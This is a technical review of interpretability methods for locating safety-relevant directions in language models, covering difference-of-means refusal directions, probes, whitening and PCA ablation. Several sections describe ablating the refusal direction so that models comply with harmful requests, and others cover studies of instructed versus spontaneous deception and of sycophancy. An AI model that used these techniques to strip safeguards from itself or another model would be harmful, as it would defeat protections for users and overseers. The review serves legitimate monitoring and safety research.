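# Methods for locating safety-relevant directions in neural network representations

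## What it means to locate a safety-relevant direction

A direction in a neural network is safety-relevant if moving the network's internal state along it changes a specified safety behaviour, such as declining a harmful request, as measured by a specified test. Most of the networks studied are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. These models compute with long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers look for directions in which moving the point makes the model refuse more often, or deceive less. Sometimes changing a single direction is enough to have a large effect. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each of 13 chat models that sharply reduced refusals when removed and caused them when added.

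Researchers look for these directions to monitor models from the inside and to understand why further training often weakens a model's safeguards. A finding's usefulness depends on which space the direction belongs to and exactly what researchers have shown about it.

### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. One run from input text to output probabilities is called a forward pass.

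Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. Leaving aside details such as normalisation, each layer makes two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

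Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the running vector, called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per possible token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model that appears often in this research, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers at each position.

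### The linear algebra, in small cases

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (3, 4). Its length is 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing the vector by its length gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Multiplying the matching entries of two directions and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.6 for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles, or orthogonal. In high-dimensional spaces, most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so even a cosine of 0.12 can be a real, if weak, alignment.

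Projecting a vector onto a direction gives the part of the vector that lies along that direction. The vector (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along (0.6, 0.8), so its projection is (1.2, 1.6). Ablation subtracts this projection, leaving (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to the direction. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of chosen directions. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane like the floor of a room, and projecting (2, 5, 7) onto the floor gives (2, 5, 0).

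An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so these are its eigenvectors, with stretch factors (eigenvalues) 3 and 1. If the matrix describes how fast a loss rises around a point, a step along (1, 1) raises the loss three times as much as an equally long step along (1, −1).

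Singular value decomposition does something similar for any matrix, square or not. It finds orthogonal input directions that the matrix sends to orthogonal output directions, and the matrix stretches each by a factor called its singular value. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) sends (0, 1) to (2, 0), a stretch of 2, and sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), a stretch of 1. Keeping only the direction with the larger stretch gives the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), the best approximation that uses a single direction.

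### Two spaces to search

Activation space is the space of the vectors inside a layer while the model runs. Adding a direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, changes a forward pass without changing the weights, so the effect ends when the intervention stops. In parameter space, each point is a full set of weights, and moving along a direction changes the model itself. That change applies to every prompt.

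*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a parameter-space counterpart of the refusal direction. It splits alignment into separate skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical answers, and scores each skill by the probability that the model gives to ideal responses. A skill's sensitive subspace is the span of the leading eigenvectors of its Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the output probabilities change when the weights change. Each skill has its own subspace, so there is no single safety direction under this definition.

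To first order, one identity connects the two spaces. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) gives it for an activation $h$ on input $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$:

$$h(x;\theta+\delta\theta) - h(x;\theta) \approx D_\theta h(x;\theta)\,\delta\theta$$

Here $D_\theta h$ contains the rate at which each activation coordinate changes with each weight. If a layer multiplies its input by a two-by-two matrix, raising the top-left weight by 0.1 shifts the output by (0.1, 0) for the input (1, 2) and by (0.3, 0) for the input (3, 0). The average shift, (0.2, 0), is a candidate for steering, but it matches neither input's shift. In the experiments in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, the averaged shift matched the weight change closely when a single gradient step produced the change, but only partly when a random search did.

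*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant it adds for every input. A steering vector therefore always has an exact equivalent among weight changes, while most weight changes have only an approximate equivalent among activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows another difference in a simplified layer: changing the MLP's weights alters what the MLP adds to the incoming stream but not the stream itself, whereas steering after the addition changes both together and generally cannot separate them.

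### Five claims in one phrase

When someone reports having found "the refusal direction" or "the deception direction", they may mean any of five things:

1. Read-out: the component along the direction reveals whether the behaviour is present.
2. Removal: ablating the direction stops the behaviour.
3. Addition: adding the direction produces the behaviour.
4. Sensitivity: small changes along the direction have a large effect on the behaviour.
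5. Specificity: changes along the direction affect nothing else.

Some theory supports the idea that a direction used to read out a concept can also be used to steer the model. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) recounts that the best-known formal version of this hypothesis has one definition tied to reading a concept out and another tied to steering, and needs a specially chosen measure of angle to unite them. In real models, a direction often works for one purpose but not the other.

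In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) describe two directions in the same small Gemma model, one that both detects and controls a behaviour and one that detects a difference but doesn't give the intended control. The first concerns formatting. When asked for data in the JSON format, the model always wrapped its answer in formatting marks. A direction taken from the model's output matrix distinguished wrapped from clean answers, and adding it removed the wrapping every time. None of 100 random directions did so. The second came from questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. The difference between the average activations on the two sets separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. Its cosine with a direction that promotes refusals was −0.06, close to chance. This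 cosine can't replace the steering experiment, because the same independent measurement also gives a cosine near chance for the formatting behaviour, which steers perfectly well.

Removing a direction can also worsen the problem it was thought to cause. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a phase of training in which small models do worse than chance at choosing between names. One direction encoded whether a name had already appeared, which made it a likely cause. Ablating it made the models even worse, while ablating random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect.

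*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show why ablation results are easy to misread. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) reads the first number. Ablation sets that number to zero, leaving $(0, y)$. If later layers use the first number, the behaviour collapses, and if they use the second, the behaviour doesn't change. In both cases, a new probe can still read the fact from the second number. Jiang saw the same in a small transformer trained to track nested brackets, where a refitted probe scored 1.000 both before and after the ablation. Ablating one direction therefore tests whether the model depends on that direction, not whether it needs the information.

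Redundant storage of this kind would also explain why adding directions can change a model's behaviour even when removing them has little effect. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, in a Gemma-2 model. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift towards flattering, approval-seeking agreement, but only 40% of the shift towards agreement that avoids conflict. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs changed the output by less than 7%.

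Sensitivity is a local property, measured by the effect of small changes, and the features a model is sensitive to may differ from those a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recognisable parts. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and then by how strongly a small change in each one shifted the model's preference for answering "True". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

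Small changes can also make an effective direction look useless. In the formatting experiment of Galeone and colleagues, every answer stayed wrapped when the push was below strength 2.5, and none did when it was above 3.5. Anyone who tried only gentle pushes and looked only at the finished text would have dismissed a direction that completely controlled the wrapping.

Specificity is the claim most likely to fail when tested. Part of the reason is that when there are more concepts than dimensions, their directions cannot all be orthogonal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in a plane. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, a unit step along one lowers the reading on each of the others by half a unit. Specificity also failed in practice when Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*,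 steered Llama-3-8B with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, but it also fell by 14% on correct statements of fact, such as that the Earth is round. An evaluation that used only false statements would have missed this second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It tested five steering methods on three models and measured nine areas of safety-related behaviour. Every method changed behaviours it was not aimed at. Suppressing refusal worsened commonsense moral judgement by up to 26%, and steering against hallucination shifted political opinions to the right in one model and to the left in another. A specificity claim is therefore more useful when it reports which other behaviours changed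 and by how much.

### Why refusal is the usual test case

Refusal is convenient to study because harmful and harmless requests are easy to collect in quantity, and a refusal is usually recognisable from its first few words. Arditi and colleagues could therefore score replies by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry", and they used a second model to judge whether the content was harmful. Steering also has a large effect on refusal, which responded best of the three kinds of behaviour that Siu and colleagues steered.

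Refusal may occupy so few dimensions partly as a by-product of how developers train it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this happens because the training examples open with the same few words, which repeatedly pushes the model's activations in the same direction. In experiments on one model with a billion parameters, when the openings were more varied, the representation was more spread out and refusal was harder to remove. Results from one small model are weak evidence for a general explanation. If the explanation is right, though, there is little reason to expect behaviours without a stock phrase to be represented as compactly.

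Even refusal involves more than one direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusing it. Adding either made models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct directions that produce the same refusal rate but different styles of refusing, from citing policy to asking for clarification. Arditi and colleagues say that the meaning of their refusal direction is unclear, and that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

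Deception is harder to locate. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B when it was told to deceive (instructed deception) with the same model when it only had an incentive to (spontaneous deception). Measured over the words of the reply, the two deception directions were far from identical, with a cosine of about 0.5, though this was also far above the chance level of 0.011. The difference matters for detecting spontaneous deception because most laboratory data on deception is of the instructed kind. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt steered the model best, even though a probe for spontaneous deception at that token did little better than guessing (53%).

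*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also divides sycophancy into echoing a user's false claim and flattering the user, and distinguishes both from agreeing because the user is right. Progress on one behaviour does not bring progress on another. In the largest comparison in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), an intervention cut sycophancy by 62% but raised refusal of harmful requests by only 2.1%, and random directions could raise refusal by as much or more.

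### The order of work

The first step is to define the behaviour narrowly enough to score it, for example as "claims a false fact when given an incentive" rather than "is deceptive". The second is to choose a space. Activations suit monitoring or steering a finished model, while weights suit studying what further training might damage. Researchers then extract candidate directions from contrasting prompts, the variance of activations, a recorded weight change or curvature. Curvature methods need an approximation because the Fisher matrix for a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries. To compare candidates, researchers measure their overlap against the overlap expected by chance in the same number of dimensions. The last step is to test a direction by removing it and adding it, doing the same with random directions of equal size, and measuring the behaviours that should not change.

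## Contrasting prompts and taking the difference of means

The simplest way to extract a candidate direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts chosen to differ in one respect, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), and their difference is (3, 1). Computing this difference of means requires no training and only a few hundred prompts. Interpreting it is harder, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, including differences the researchers didn't consider.

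### The procedure

The first step is to prepare the prompts. Ideally, each prompt in one class has a counterpart in the other with the same length, format and topic, so that subtracting the means cancels those features.

Next, researchers choose the token positions at which to read the activations. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so activations in the middle of a request contain no information about the words that follow. Researchers therefore usually read activations at the end of the request, or at the chat template markers between the user's request and the model's reply. These markers are the same for every prompt, so any difference between their activations comes from what the model has computed about the request.

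An experiment can also guide the choice of token. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and on a false version with Chicago in place of Toronto. They copied the activation at one token and layer from the true run into the false run, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, copying had a strong effect in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and over the last token of the prompt. The name probably encodes the city, and the last token already encodes the answer, so they looked for truth at the end of the statement.

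For token position $i$ and layer $l$, with prompt sets $D_+$ and $D_-$, the difference of means is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

Averaging shrinks the random differences between prompts but does not remove them. Suppose each of Gemma 2-2B's 2,304 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With 128 prompts per class, the error in the difference of means has a typical length of 6, the square root of 2 × 2,304 / 128. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true differences is then about 0.89 if the true difference has length 12, but only about 0.45 if it has length 3. These figures are a rough guide because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

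The last step is to choose among the candidates, of which there are 160 in a model with 32 layers and five template tokens. Some will look good by luck on the prompts that produced them, so researchers compare candidates on held-out prompts and report results on a third set. They can pick the candidate that best separates the classes or the one that most changes the model's behaviour, and these are often different.

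### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues made this procedure the standard way to study refusal. Their earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, describes the difference of means as a common technique that had already worked well for other concepts. According to the post, they first tried to trace the individual model components that produce refusal, and turned to directions when that gave little insight.

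The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose among the candidate directions.

To compare candidates without generating full replies, they used the fact that each model begins its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability of those tokens at the start of the reply, the refusal score is

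$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They chose the direction whose removal gave the lowest score on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make refusal likely on harmless instructions. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. And it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Near the output, a direction may simply promote the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from writing that word without revealing anything about how it decides to refuse.

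The sharp changes in refusal described earlier appeared when the researchers tested the chosen direction on new prompts, including 100 harmful requests that the unaltered models nearly always refused. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position, but added it only at the layer it came from. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

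In the earlier forum post, the researchers selected directions only for their effect when removed, so the refusals that appeared when they added them were an independent check. In the paper, inducing refusal is one of the selection conditions, so the same result is less surprising, although the test prompts were new. Removing the direction had modest side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues call the work an existence proof and say their extraction method is probably not the best.

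### How the contrast determines what is found

In this experiment, the models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. The difference between the two sets could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts that the model treats alike should isolate recognition of harm, and comparing refused with answered prompts that are equally harmful should isolate refusal.

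Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful instructions that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They measured whether the activations for these instructions were closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions or to the cluster of answered harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the template, the activations clustered by whether the model refused, so answered harmful instructions were grouped with answered harmless ones. The same prompts therefore yield a harmfulness direction at one token and a refusal direction a few tokens later.

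This clustering alone doesn't prove that the model represents harm and refusal separately, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the model might have misjudged the harmfulness of exactly those instructions it handled wrongly. The steering experiment described earlier is stronger evidence, since only the harmfulness direction reliably changed the model's judgement of harm. The distinction can also help detect harmful requests. Using the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues correctly classified 75% of harmful requests reworded to sound persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to flag unsafe content.

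The choice of layer also affects how similar the directions appear. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to extract harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28. A researcher who examined only the middle layers might therefore conclude that harmfulness and refusal are nearly the same, even though their directions are distinct near the end of the network.

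"Refusal" can also mean declining either a dangerous request or a question the model can't answer. *Two Refusals or One?* computes a difference of means for each kind in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. The average is about three times what unrelated directions would typically give in that model's 4,096 dimensions, but it still means the two are nearly perpendicular. A direction found from one kind of refusal therefore can't be relied on for the other without a test. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* similarly reports that, after ablation of a direction taken from safety refusals, models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

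Comparisons like these need controls, because two sets of prompts may look alike only because they share a template. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 groups of four prompts. Each group has one prompt refused for lack of knowledge, one refused for safety, and an answered control for each. If a shared template made the refused prompts look alike, they should be more similar to each other than the controls are. They were less similar at every layer, which rules out that explanation.

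Marks and Tegmark's work on truth shows how a well-chosen second dataset can cancel a confound, a feature that differs along with the one of interest. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of statements about which country a city is in had a correlation of 0.85 with their probability, so contrasting true and false statements could easily yield a direction for probability instead. Inserting "not" reversed the correlation, to −0.63, because false statements such as "Paris is not in France" end in a very likely word. Combining the two datasets keeps the difference in truth and largely cancels the difference in probability.

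### Choosing the layer by separability

If the goal is to detect unsafe requests and not to explain refusals, it makes sense to pick the layer where the two classes are easiest to tell apart. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, did this with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. For each layer, it finds the direction $w$ that makes the gap between the class averages as large as possible relative to the spread within each class:

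$$w^* = \arg\max_w \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w} \;\propto\; S_W^{-1}(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0)$$

$S_B$ measures the spread between the class averages, $S_W$ measures the spread within the classes, and $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts. The researchers computed this direction from 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts per domain. They then scored 100 held-out prompts and kept the layer with the highest AUROC, which is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Finally, they trained a linear probe on that layer. The probe computes $f(h) = w^\top h + b$ and classifies a prompt by the sign of the result.

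They tested this on eight small models, including four text generators with one to three billion parameters. The layer the method selected was always within 0.015 AUROC of the best layer in the comparisons they ran. With Llama-3.2-3B, the probes' F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses, with 1 the best) was 0.99 on financial requests, 0.87 on prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, and only 0.74 on subtle hate speech. The probes beat five ready-made safety classifiers in every comparison, but they had the advantage of being trained on examples from the same datasets.

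Ermellino and colleagues also argue that the direction is causal, and this part of the evidence is weak. They subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of the probe's own unit direction $\hat w$ from the activations of unsafe prompts and ran the same probe again. Nearly all the prompts switched to "safe", while subtracting random directions had almost no effect. This had to happen, because

$$f(h - \alpha \hat w) = f(h) - \alpha\,\lVert w \rVert$$

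so a large enough $\alpha$ makes any linear probe change its mind. The experiment never looked at what the language model wrote. Arditi and colleagues did, which is why their results bear on behaviour.

High separability can also come from the wording of the prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) finds that probes for harmful requests rely on trigger words and surface patterns and perform poorly on new kinds of data. In *The Illusion of Intent*, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe that had lost its information would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the remaining cues led the probe to rank most benign prompts above malicious ones. *harmfulness directions in olmo* also warns that a high AUROC on familiar data is often misleading.

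A useful control is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied this control to Qwen3-1.7B, which sometimes responds that it doesn't know an answer and sometimes makes one up. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text-only classifier at predicting which would happen. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, its advantage was about 3 points or less, which was within the noise.

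### The covariance confound

The difference of means ignores how much the activations vary within each class. This is a problem when the classes also differ in something like length or formality. If harmful prompts tend to be longer than harmless ones, the mean difference reflects both harm and length, and may reflect length more.

Whitening is a partial remedy. It rescales the activations so that within each class they vary equally in all directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance matrix, which has each coordinate's variance on its diagonal and the relationships between coordinates elsewhere. The whitened activations are $\Sigma^{-1/2}h$. Taking the difference of means there and expressing it as a direction for reading the original activations gives

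$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class averages. This is the same direction that linear discriminant analysis finds.

Suppose the first coordinate tracks length and the second tracks harm. The mean difference is (3, 1), the within-class variances are 9 and 0.25, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Whitening divides each entry by its variance:

$$w = (3/9,\; 1/0.25) \approx (0.33,\; 4)$$

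The cosine between this and the original difference is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.33 + 1 \times 4}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{0.33^2+4^2}} \approx 0.39$$

which is an angle of about 67 degrees. The plain difference points mainly along length because the raw gap there is three times as large. But lengths vary so much that this gap is only one standard deviation, while the gap in harm is two. Along the plain difference the classes are 1.1 standard deviations apart, and along the whitened direction they are 2.2 apart. If the values follow bell curves, that raises the accuracy of a simple classifier from about 71% to 87%.

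The choice between the plain difference and the whitened direction matters even more for ablation. In this example, a harmful and a harmless prompt of the same length have representations that differ by (0, 1). Ablating the plain difference leaves 90% of their gap in harm, so a later layer that uses the harm coordinate can still distinguish them. Ablating the whitened direction leaves less than 1%. A researcher who ablated only the plain difference could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use harm.

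Whitening gives more weight to coordinates that vary less within each class, whether or not they are the cause. If harm had been the highly variable coordinate and length the stable one, whitening would have favoured length. A stock phrase that appears in every harmful prompt and no harmless one also gets more weight, because it varies very little within each class. Whitening also needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 prompts in two classes has rank at most 498, so in a space of 2,048 dimensions it has no inverse. Analysts must add a small constant to every variance or first reduce the number of dimensions.

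The plain difference is sometimes the better choice. Marks and Tegmark consider a feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and the other feature along (0.6, 0.8). The other feature has the same average in both classes, so it cancels, and the mean difference points exactly along truth. If the other feature varies a lot, whitening turns the direction towards (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to that feature's direction but has a cosine of only 0.8 with truth. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, makes a similar adjustment, which helps it classify but moves it away from the direction the model uses. In their experiments, plain differences classified about as well as other probes, and intervening along them had more effect on the model's answers.

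Kazei's experiment shows the opposite problem in a real model. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, while its 402 wrong answers included many about earlier events. The difference in means between the two groups therefore reflected topic and date. It lay 63 degrees from the direction of a probe that standardised the activations, reduced them to 16 dimensions and then applied logistic regression. A second probe, fitted to the activations before the model's final normalisation step, separated the groups equally well, but its direction had half the effect when added. Relative to its strength, the most effective direction was one Kazei optimised directly to produce the opening words of a refusal. Even strong steering turned only about a third of the wrong answers into full refusals, although nearly all of them began like one.

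In a forum post, an independent researcher tested the confound on safety probes by comparing three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering it by addition, and suppressing it by ablation. The experiments covered refusal in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral models and sycophancy in Llama-3, using directions from both the difference of means and logistic regression. Steering worked in every case, but ablation often failed. In Gemma-2, ablating the plain mean difference raised refusals by 3 percentage points. The researcher then removed the direction of greatest within-class variation, a simpler correction than full whitening, and recomputed the difference. Ablating this new direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

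The correction mattered more where the cosine between the plain and corrected directions was lower. The cosine was at least 0.92 for both behaviours in Llama-3, where the plain difference already worked, 0.54 for Gemma-2, and 0.12 for Mistral. In Mistral, the plain difference detected refusal no better than chance, which contradicts the post's summary that every direction detected its behaviour well. Ablating the direction found by logistic regression had no effect on sycophancy in Llama-3, so logistic regression was not a reliable alternative.

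From these results, the author proposes using the plain difference if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise, then checking the choice by ablation. Across 22 tests, this rule found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed and gave a warning in the other five. That record is weaker than it sounds, because the author chose the threshold after seeing the same data, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given identical results. Later layers might also rebuild a signal after ablation removes it, which would make a direction the model uses look irrelevant. The author is least confident that the threshold would carry over to behaviours other than refusal and sycophancy.

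## Finding principal components and ablating them

The difference of means gives one direction for each pair of prompt sets. When a behaviour may depend on several directions, or the prompts are unlabelled, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a set of vectors and returns an ordered list of directions, starting with the one along which the vectors vary most. The calculation uses no information about behaviour, so a leading component is only a candidate for a safety-relevant direction. Its relevance depends on which vectors were analysed and how the model behaves when researchers remove the component.

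### Computing the components

Take four activations in two dimensions: (12, 2), (8, −2), (11, −1) and (9, 1). The first step is to subtract their mean, (10, 0), which leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second is to compute the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top$$

which here has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The third is to find its eigenvectors. They are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 4 and 1. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector, so the first component accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the total variance. Most software gets the same directions from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred activations.

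If the activations are not centred first, the leading singular vector in this example is almost exactly (1, 0). This is the direction of the mean, so it describes where the activations are rather than how they differ. The sign of a component is also arbitrary. Because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally correct, researchers need other evidence to decide which way along a component means "more refusal".

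Principal component analysis works on any set of vectors. Safety researchers have applied it to raw activations, to differences between paired activations, to the directions of many trained probes, and to the shifts in activations that safety training causes. The choice of vectors matters more than any later choice because it determines which kind of variation is largest.

### Removing a subspace

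Let the columns of $U$ be the chosen components, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the others, and let $m$ be a reference point. Ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - UU^\top(h-m)$$

The product $U^\top(h-m)$ gives the activation's coordinates along the chosen components, measured from the reference point. Multiplying by $U$ turns those coordinates back into a vector, which the formula subtracts. The part of the activation orthogonal to the components stays the same.

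The formula fails if the columns of $U$ are not orthogonal, and removing such directions one at a time fails too. Removing (1, 0) and then (0.6, 0.8) from the vector (2, 1) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), although the two directions span the whole plane and nothing should remain. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, avoid this problem by computing one projection from all the directions together. With the directions as the rows of $V$, the projection is

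$$P = V^\top(VV^\top)^{\dagger}V$$

where † marks the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists even when some directions duplicate others.

The reference point $m$ is usually either zero or the mean activation. Suppose the activations along a component average 10, with a standard deviation of 1. Setting the component to zero ($m = 0$) moves it ten standard deviations from its mean, so the model's behaviour might change because later layers receive an unusual input rather than because information was lost. Setting it to its mean ($m = \bar h$) removes the differences between prompts along that component but keeps the constant part, which later layers may rely on.

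Replacing a component with its mean can also mislead, because the mean depends on which prompts are averaged. For example, a component might average 8 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, in a model that refuses whenever the value exceeds 4. Setting the component to zero stops all refusals, but setting it to 5, the mean of both sets, makes the model refuse everything. A researcher who measured only refusals of harmful prompts would see no effect from the mean replacement, even though the model uses the component. Arditi et al. and Wang et al. both ablate to zero.

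Variance is not a guide to importance under either choice of $m$. Suppose component 1 has a variance of 100, component 2 has a variance of 1, both have a mean of zero, and the refusal score is three times the second coordinate. Ablating component 1 removes about 99% of the variance but changes no refusal scores. For example, the activation (20, 2) becomes (0, 2), and its refusal score stays at 6. Ablating component 2 removes about 1% of the variance and sets every refusal score to zero.

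In a real transformer, ablating component 1 might change refusal behaviour even though that component contains no information about refusal. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP block. If the activation (20, 2) is scaled to length 1, ablating component 1 raises the second coordinate, which carries the refusal signal, from about 0.1 to 1. Researchers therefore need to compare an ablation's effect on behaviour with the effects of other removals of similar size.

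### Raw activations

The largest variation in raw activations often comes from features such as topic, length and format. It can also come from outlier dimensions, a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. If one coordinate of a 2,304-dimensional residual stream has a standard deviation of 100 and all the others have a standard deviation of 1, that coordinate accounts for 81% of the variance, and the first component points almost exactly along it. A unit-length component with an entry close to 1 or −1 is a sign of this problem. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation before the analysis prevents it, but also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise. Centring cancels a coordinate that is very large but nearly constant, whereas the first direction of an uncentred SVD points mostly along it.

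Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, nevertheless built a detector of harmful prompts from the first component of raw activations. The detector needs no harmful examples. It computes the first component $c$ from the last-token activations of 200 harmless instructions, and then measures the angle between each new activation and that component:

$$\theta(h) = \arccos\frac{h\cdot c}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

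The method fits a bell curve to the angles of the 200 harmless prompts and gives each new prompt a higher score the less probable its angle is under that curve. Angles that are too large or too small raise the score equally. This was necessary because harmful prompts had larger angles to the component than harmless ones in one model family (about 103 degrees versus 67) and smaller angles in the other (about 76 versus 105).

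The experiment used two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, each in three versions: before chat training, after chat training, and with the refusal direction removed from the weights. The AUROC for distinguishing 520 harmful prompts from 520 ordinary instructions was between 0.937 and 0.964. The AUROC for distinguishing the harmful prompts from 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive was 1.000 in all six models.

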